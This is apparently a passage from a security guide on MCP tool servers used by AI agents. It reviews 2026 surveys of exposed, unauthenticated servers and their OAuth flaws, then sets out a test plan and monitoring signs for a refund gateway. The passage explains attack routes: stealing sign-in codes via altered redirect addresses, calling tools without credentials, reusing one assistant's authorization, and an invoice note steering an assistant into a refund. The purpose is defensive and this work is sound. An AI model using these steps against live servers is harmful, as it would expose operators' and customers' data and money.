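An agent can also cause harm without any attacker, by combining facts. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that uses a calendar, locations, emails and contacts to infer relationships that no single source reveals. They compare this with an old problem in databases, where someone can learn a protected fact by combining the answers to several permitted queries. The database defences of auditing queries and adding noise don't transfer directly to an agent that combines text from many tools. In their review of 89 sources, the two main unsolved problems were limits on what an agent may learn by combining permitted results and enforcement at the moment of each call.

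## What surveys of live servers found, and how to test a deployment

If nothing checks who is calling an agent's tools, an attacker can call them directly without having to deceive the agent. Researchers who scanned the internet for MCP servers in 2026 found thousands with no such check.

### Finding 7,973 live servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for text typical of MCP servers. They found 28,715 candidates, counting each combination of IP address and port once. They sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

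| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers checked a random sample of the servers without authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The share of servers that expose something valuable is therefore lower than the 40.55% that lack authentication.

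Static keys keep out casual visitors, but people often store them insecurely. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) describes a study by Hush Security of about 82,000 configuration files for coding agents. In 12% of the places where a credential belonged, the file contained the credential itself. Hush did not test these credentials, so some may no longer work.

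### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

To test the OAuth servers more closely, Zhou and colleagues had to register as a new client at each one. Registering by hand would have taken too long, so they kept only servers that advertised dynamic registration, and then removed those they couldn't test from start to finish.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 2,428 |
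| No registration endpoint advertised | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicate of another server | 387 | 731 |
| No authentication required after all | 32 | 699 |
| Advertised endpoint did not exist | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or execution failed | 207 | 442 |
| Company access controls blocked outsiders | 316 | 126 |
| Sign-in finished without any user action | 7 | 119 |

The researchers connected a coding assistant to each of the 119 servers and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each sign-in, from the first request to the token, and checked for missing protections. It also sent altered requests, such as one with a different redirect address. It raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. They did not take any real user's data.

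They sorted the flaws into nine types in four categories:

| Category | Servers affected | Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | 115 (96.6%) | Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| | | The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Clients on users' own machines | 102 (85.7%) | Sign-in works without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
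| | | The consent page omits the redirect address | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | 34 (28.6%) | The server doesn't check the redirect address strictly | 28 |
| | | A one-time code works more than once | 6 |
| | | The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 |
| Delegated authorization | 18 (15.1%) | PKCE protects the first sign-in but not the one at the outside service | 12 |
| | | An attacker can alter a return address stored inside `state` | 7 |

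Every server had at least one flaw. The counts in the last column add up to 335, ten more than the reported total, so the published figures contain a small error somewhere.

One server, which lets AI tools edit documents in a shared workspace, had two of these flaws. It did not strictly check the redirect address, and it did not require PKCE. An attacker could write a sign-in link with their own redirect address and no PKCE. If a user followed the link and approved, the one-time code went to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token. Zhou and colleagues blame both flaws. A strict check of the redirect address would have prevented this attack, but requiring PKCE probably would not have, because an attacker who writes the link can include their own PKCE challenge.

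### What can be inferred from 119 servers

The 96.6% applies only to servers that offer open registration and that an outsider could test fully, which are 4.9% of the OAuth servers in the study. The refund gateway would not have been among them because it registers its adapters in advance. The 316 servers with company access controls, which were probably better protected than average, were also excluded. For all 2,428 OAuth servers, the study shows only that at least 115, or 4.7%, had a registration flaw.

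The definition also raises the figure. Open registration is meant to let unknown clients supply their own redirect addresses, so almost any server that offers it will have the most common flaw, which 114 of the 119 servers had. A victim still has to follow a link and approve the request, and a careful user might notice a strange address on the consent page. But 72 of the servers didn't show the address, so at least 67 had both flaws.

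The PKCE result is more informative. Open registration gives a server no reason to let clients skip PKCE or use its weak form, yet 81 servers allowed one or both.

### Why another audit found 92%

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a single-author audit published in August, reports that 380 of the 414 servers tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories, FOFA and Shodan. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla ran security tests on 414 of them. The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports, on problems such as database queries that an attacker could rewrite.

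A server without OAuth can still require authentication, such as an API key. By Padilla's measure, 5,545 of the servers in the May study (69.5%) also lacked OAuth. Padilla separately counted servers whose tools worked without any credential, and the only scan with a figure found 106 of 464 (22.8%). The paper's discussion nevertheless calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", which contradicts its own count.

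The sampling method pushed the figure up further. Padilla sent each server an opening message without a credential and confirmed only those that answered it successfully. A server that requires a token on every request, as MCP's authorization rules require, would have returned an error and been excluded. The sample could therefore include few OAuth servers, however common they were.

Other surveys differ in which messages the researchers sent. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about 70% of exposed servers listed their tools to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool. Some servers leave the tool list open by design. Anthropic describes lazy authentication, in which some tools work immediately and users sign in only when they reach a tool that needs their account. A scan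 that only requested the tool list would count such a server as unprotected.

The newest figures come from the blog post *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), which is based on checks that an MCP directory ran on 30 November. They cover only servers listed in that directory.

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No authentication | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.6%) |
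| Zhou and colleagues | No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) |
| Padilla | No OAuth | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| Padilla, one scan | Tools work without a credential | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |
| Wiz | Tool list open to anyone | About 70% |
| Wiz | Real data returned to anyone | About 42% |
| Aleinikov | Tool list open to anyone | 4,664 of 8,774 (53%) |

The population is also hard to count. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 IP addresses on 28 April 2026, with 177 of them at one address. Eight days later the count was above 21,000, though Censys had begun scanning for MCP only on 24 April and was still finding servers that already existed. At least one server, which offered a production database configuration and what looked like numerous API keys, was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test. Servers also disappear quickly.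 Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later.

None of these surveys can estimate how many company gateways are secure, because most of those gateways are on private networks that the scanners can't reach. The surveys do show that an operator shouldn't assume a server checks its callers just because it supports OAuth.

### Testing the refund gateway

An operator can test a deployment by sending requests that the gateway should refuse. The tests should run on a copy that has the same load balancer, sign-on service, policies and network rules as the live system and is connected to the payment service's test mode.

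The first test uses a valid request. Clerk 27 has approved a $140 refund on invoice 4471, and the adapter instance `accounts-17` sends a signed request with the clerk's token. The gateway must accept it, because a gateway that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

Each test changes one thing. Except in the signature and replay tests, the tester re-signs the changed request with a new nonce and the current time. Every test except the replay also needs a new invoice and approval. Otherwise the gateway might refuse the request for a reason the test wasn't meant to check.

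| Test | Request | Expected response | Expected log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid request | No change | 200 and one refund | `caller=accounts-17 user=clerk-27 decision=allow amount=140.00` |
| No credential | Remove the token and signature | 401 | `caller=none decision=refuse reason=no_credential` |
| Another adapter's ID | Use the coding assistant's own key and token, but write `accounts-assistant` in the body | 403 | `caller=coding-04 claimed=accounts-assistant decision=refuse reason=insufficient_scope` |
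| Altered body | Change 140 dollars to 190 after signing | 401 | `caller=unverified key=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=body_hash` |
| Replay | Send the valid request again, unchanged, 10 seconds later | 401 | `caller=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=nonce_used` |
| Wrong audience | Use a token issued for the supplier's invoice archive | 401 | `caller=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=wrong_audience` |
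| Expired token | Use a token that expired a minute ago | 401 | `caller=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=token_expired` |
| Excess scope | Request a refund with a token for `invoices:read` only | 403, naming `refunds:write` | `caller=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=insufficient_scope` |
| Excess amount | Request a 210-dollar refund that the clerk has approved | 403 | `caller=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=adapter_limit amount=210.00` |
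| Revoked identity | Block `accounts-17`, then use its unexpired token | 401 | `caller=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=identity_revoked` |
| Policy service unavailable | Stop the policy service, then send a valid request | 503 | `caller=accounts-17 decision=refuse reason=policy_unavailable` |
| Direct call to the tool | Call the payment service from the adapter's machine | No connection | Nothing at the gateway; `source=accounts-17 destination=payments decision=block` at the firewall |

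The Model Context Protocol specifies the response codes for bad tokens and missing scopes, and the company chooses the other codes and the names of the reasons.

After all the tests, the payment service should list exactly one new refund, for 140 dollars. This check matters more than the response codes, because a faulty gateway could send the money and then return an error.

The log entry shows which check refused the request. For example, the altered refund of 190 dollars exceeds the clerk's approval of 140, so the gateway might refuse it even if the body hash check didn't work. The entry should not name `accounts-17` as the caller in that test, because the gateway never verified that `accounts-17` sent the altered body.

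*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that MCP servers log every tool call with its full parameter values. For the refund gateway, this means recording the invoice, amount and destination. The log should contain a short fingerprint of each token instead of the token itself, so that someone who reads the log can't use the token.

Several tests need more than one request:

- **Amount.** A refund of 200.00 dollars should pass and one of 200.01 should fail. The clerk's own limit is 500 dollars, so only the adapter's limit can cause the refusal.
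- **Replay.** The tester should send the copy to every gateway server, in case they don't share a list of used nonces.
- **Revocation.** The tester should send a new request every second and record how long the gateway keeps accepting them. Another instance, `accounts-18`, should continue to work.
- **Unavailable services.** A slow policy service can cause different errors from one that has stopped. The tester should try both, then do the same with the list of used nonces.
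- **Direct call.** The firewall is only half of the protection. The tester should also call the payment service from a machine that can reach it, using whatever credentials the adapter holds. The payment service should refuse.

The flaws reported in the May study suggest four tests for the sign-on service. The tester should try to register an unknown client, start a sign-in without PKCE, change one character of the redirect address, and redeem a one-time code twice. The service should refuse the first three requests and the second use of the code.

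### Testing the assembled system

Developers usually test each component separately, which makes a fault easy to locate, but components that each pass their own tests can still form an insecure system. On the 12 servers that used PKCE for only one of two sign-ins, a test of the first sign-in would have passed. The Agent Governance Toolkit's tests called its functions for verifying identity, but its request handlers did not.

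A server can also apply one caller's authorization to another. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP servers that store the result of a successful authorization and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them. If the refund gateway did this, it would accept a refund request from the coding assistant once the accounts assistant had issued a refund. A tester who restarted the gateway between testing the two assistants would miss the fault, because the restart would clear the stored result. To find it, the tester has to send an allowed request from one assistant and then a forbidden request from the other, without a restart.

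The tests should also cover every route into the system. Even if requests through the load balancer are safe, a caller who sends one straight to the gateway's internal address could forge the load balancer's header. If the gateway accepts MCP requests as well as ordinary web requests, both need the full set of tests.

Standard test suites cover part of this work. According to *MCPGuard* (2026), MCP's official conformance framework runs clients and servers through set scenarios and checks their observable behaviour. This can reveal a server that breaks the protocol, but not one that lacks the company's refund limit, because that limit isn't part of the protocol.

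The tester should also make sure that each test can fail. For example, they can turn off the audience check in the test copy and rerun the wrong-audience test. If the test still passes, either another check refused the request or the test never reached the audience check, so the result doesn't show whether the audience check works.

### Choosing cases instead of repeating them

Most of the gateway's checks are deterministic, meaning the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Sending the 210-dollar request 1,000 times therefore reveals no more than sending it once, and the tester learns more by trying a new case.

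Suppose the gateway skips the amount check for refunds in euros, and one request in 10,000 is in euros. If a tester sends 1,000 requests chosen at random from normal traffic, the chance of missing the fault is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A tester who lists the currencies and tries each one will find it in a few minutes.

To choose test cases, a tester can list everything that affects the decision, then pick values on both sides of each limit and some invalid ones. For the amount, these include 200.00, 200.01, zero, a negative number, a missing value and two different amounts in one request. For identity, the tester can try every assistant with every tool, since three assistants and eight tools make only 24 combinations.

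Random requests are still useful for finding malformed input that nobody thought of. Padilla sent servers messages with missing fields, unknown commands and deeply nested data, and found that 52 servers handled them badly.

The tester should repeat a test many times if its result depends on timing or on a model. If two copies of a refund request arrive together, the gateway might reject the second in one trial and accept both in the next. If a note on an invoice leads the assistant to request a refund in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will show no failure. The gateway's own checks should refuse a forbidden refund every time, whatever the model does.

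The company should repeat the full set of tests after any change to the gateway, the load balancer, the sign-on service or the list of tools. It can also send the live gateway a request without a credential every few minutes. If that request succeeds, something has turned authentication off.

### Signs to monitor in use

An attack on a server without authentication may leave no failed logins. Wiz explains that the server sends the same kind of request to the tool, with the same stored credential, whether or not the caller is legitimate. An operator who watches only for a rise in refused requests would miss such an attack, so the log of allowed requests needs review too.

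| Sign | What to look for | Possible harmless cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous callers | Allowed requests with no caller or a default name | A tool that is meant to be public | Find out which tool answered, and require a credential |
| One identity from many hosts | One instance's key in use at two addresses at once | A container that moved to another machine | Revoke that instance's key |
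| Unused scopes | Scopes that an identity hasn't used for 90 days | Work that happens once a year | Ask the owner, then remove the scope |
| Growing grants | More scopes, more tools or higher limits than in the original registration | New work that the owner approved | Match each increase to an approval |

The refund gateway should allow no anonymous calls. Refused anonymous calls are normal on a server that the public can reach, but on a private network they mean some program is misconfigured or trying to gain unauthorized access.

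The number of addresses where an identity should appear depends on what it covers. The accounts assistant runs as 50 instances, so its deployment identity should appear at about 50 addresses, while the key for `accounts-17` should appear at only one. A restarted container may get a new address, so the operator should look for an instance's key being used at two addresses within the same few minutes. Engineers' laptops move between networks all day, so for them an unfamiliar device is a better sign of misuse than an unfamiliar address. If all callers come through one load balancer, the gateway has to record their original addresses, or they will all appear to come from the same one.

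Unused scopes do no harm until someone steals the credential. Hush found that 53% of the exposed credentials whose scope it could classify gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of those with a known expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default. An operator can check whether anything still needs a seemingly unused scope by removing it and watching for refused requests.

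Grants tend to grow through small changes that each seem reasonable. Suppose the accounts assistant starts with permission to read invoices and issue refunds, then gains permission to edit customers' addresses in March and to send payouts to suppliers in June. Comparing its permissions with the previous month's shows at most one addition, but comparing them with the original registration shows that they have doubled and that the assistant can now send money to people who never paid the company. The finance systems team should then decide whether the payouts belong to a separate assistant with its own identity.
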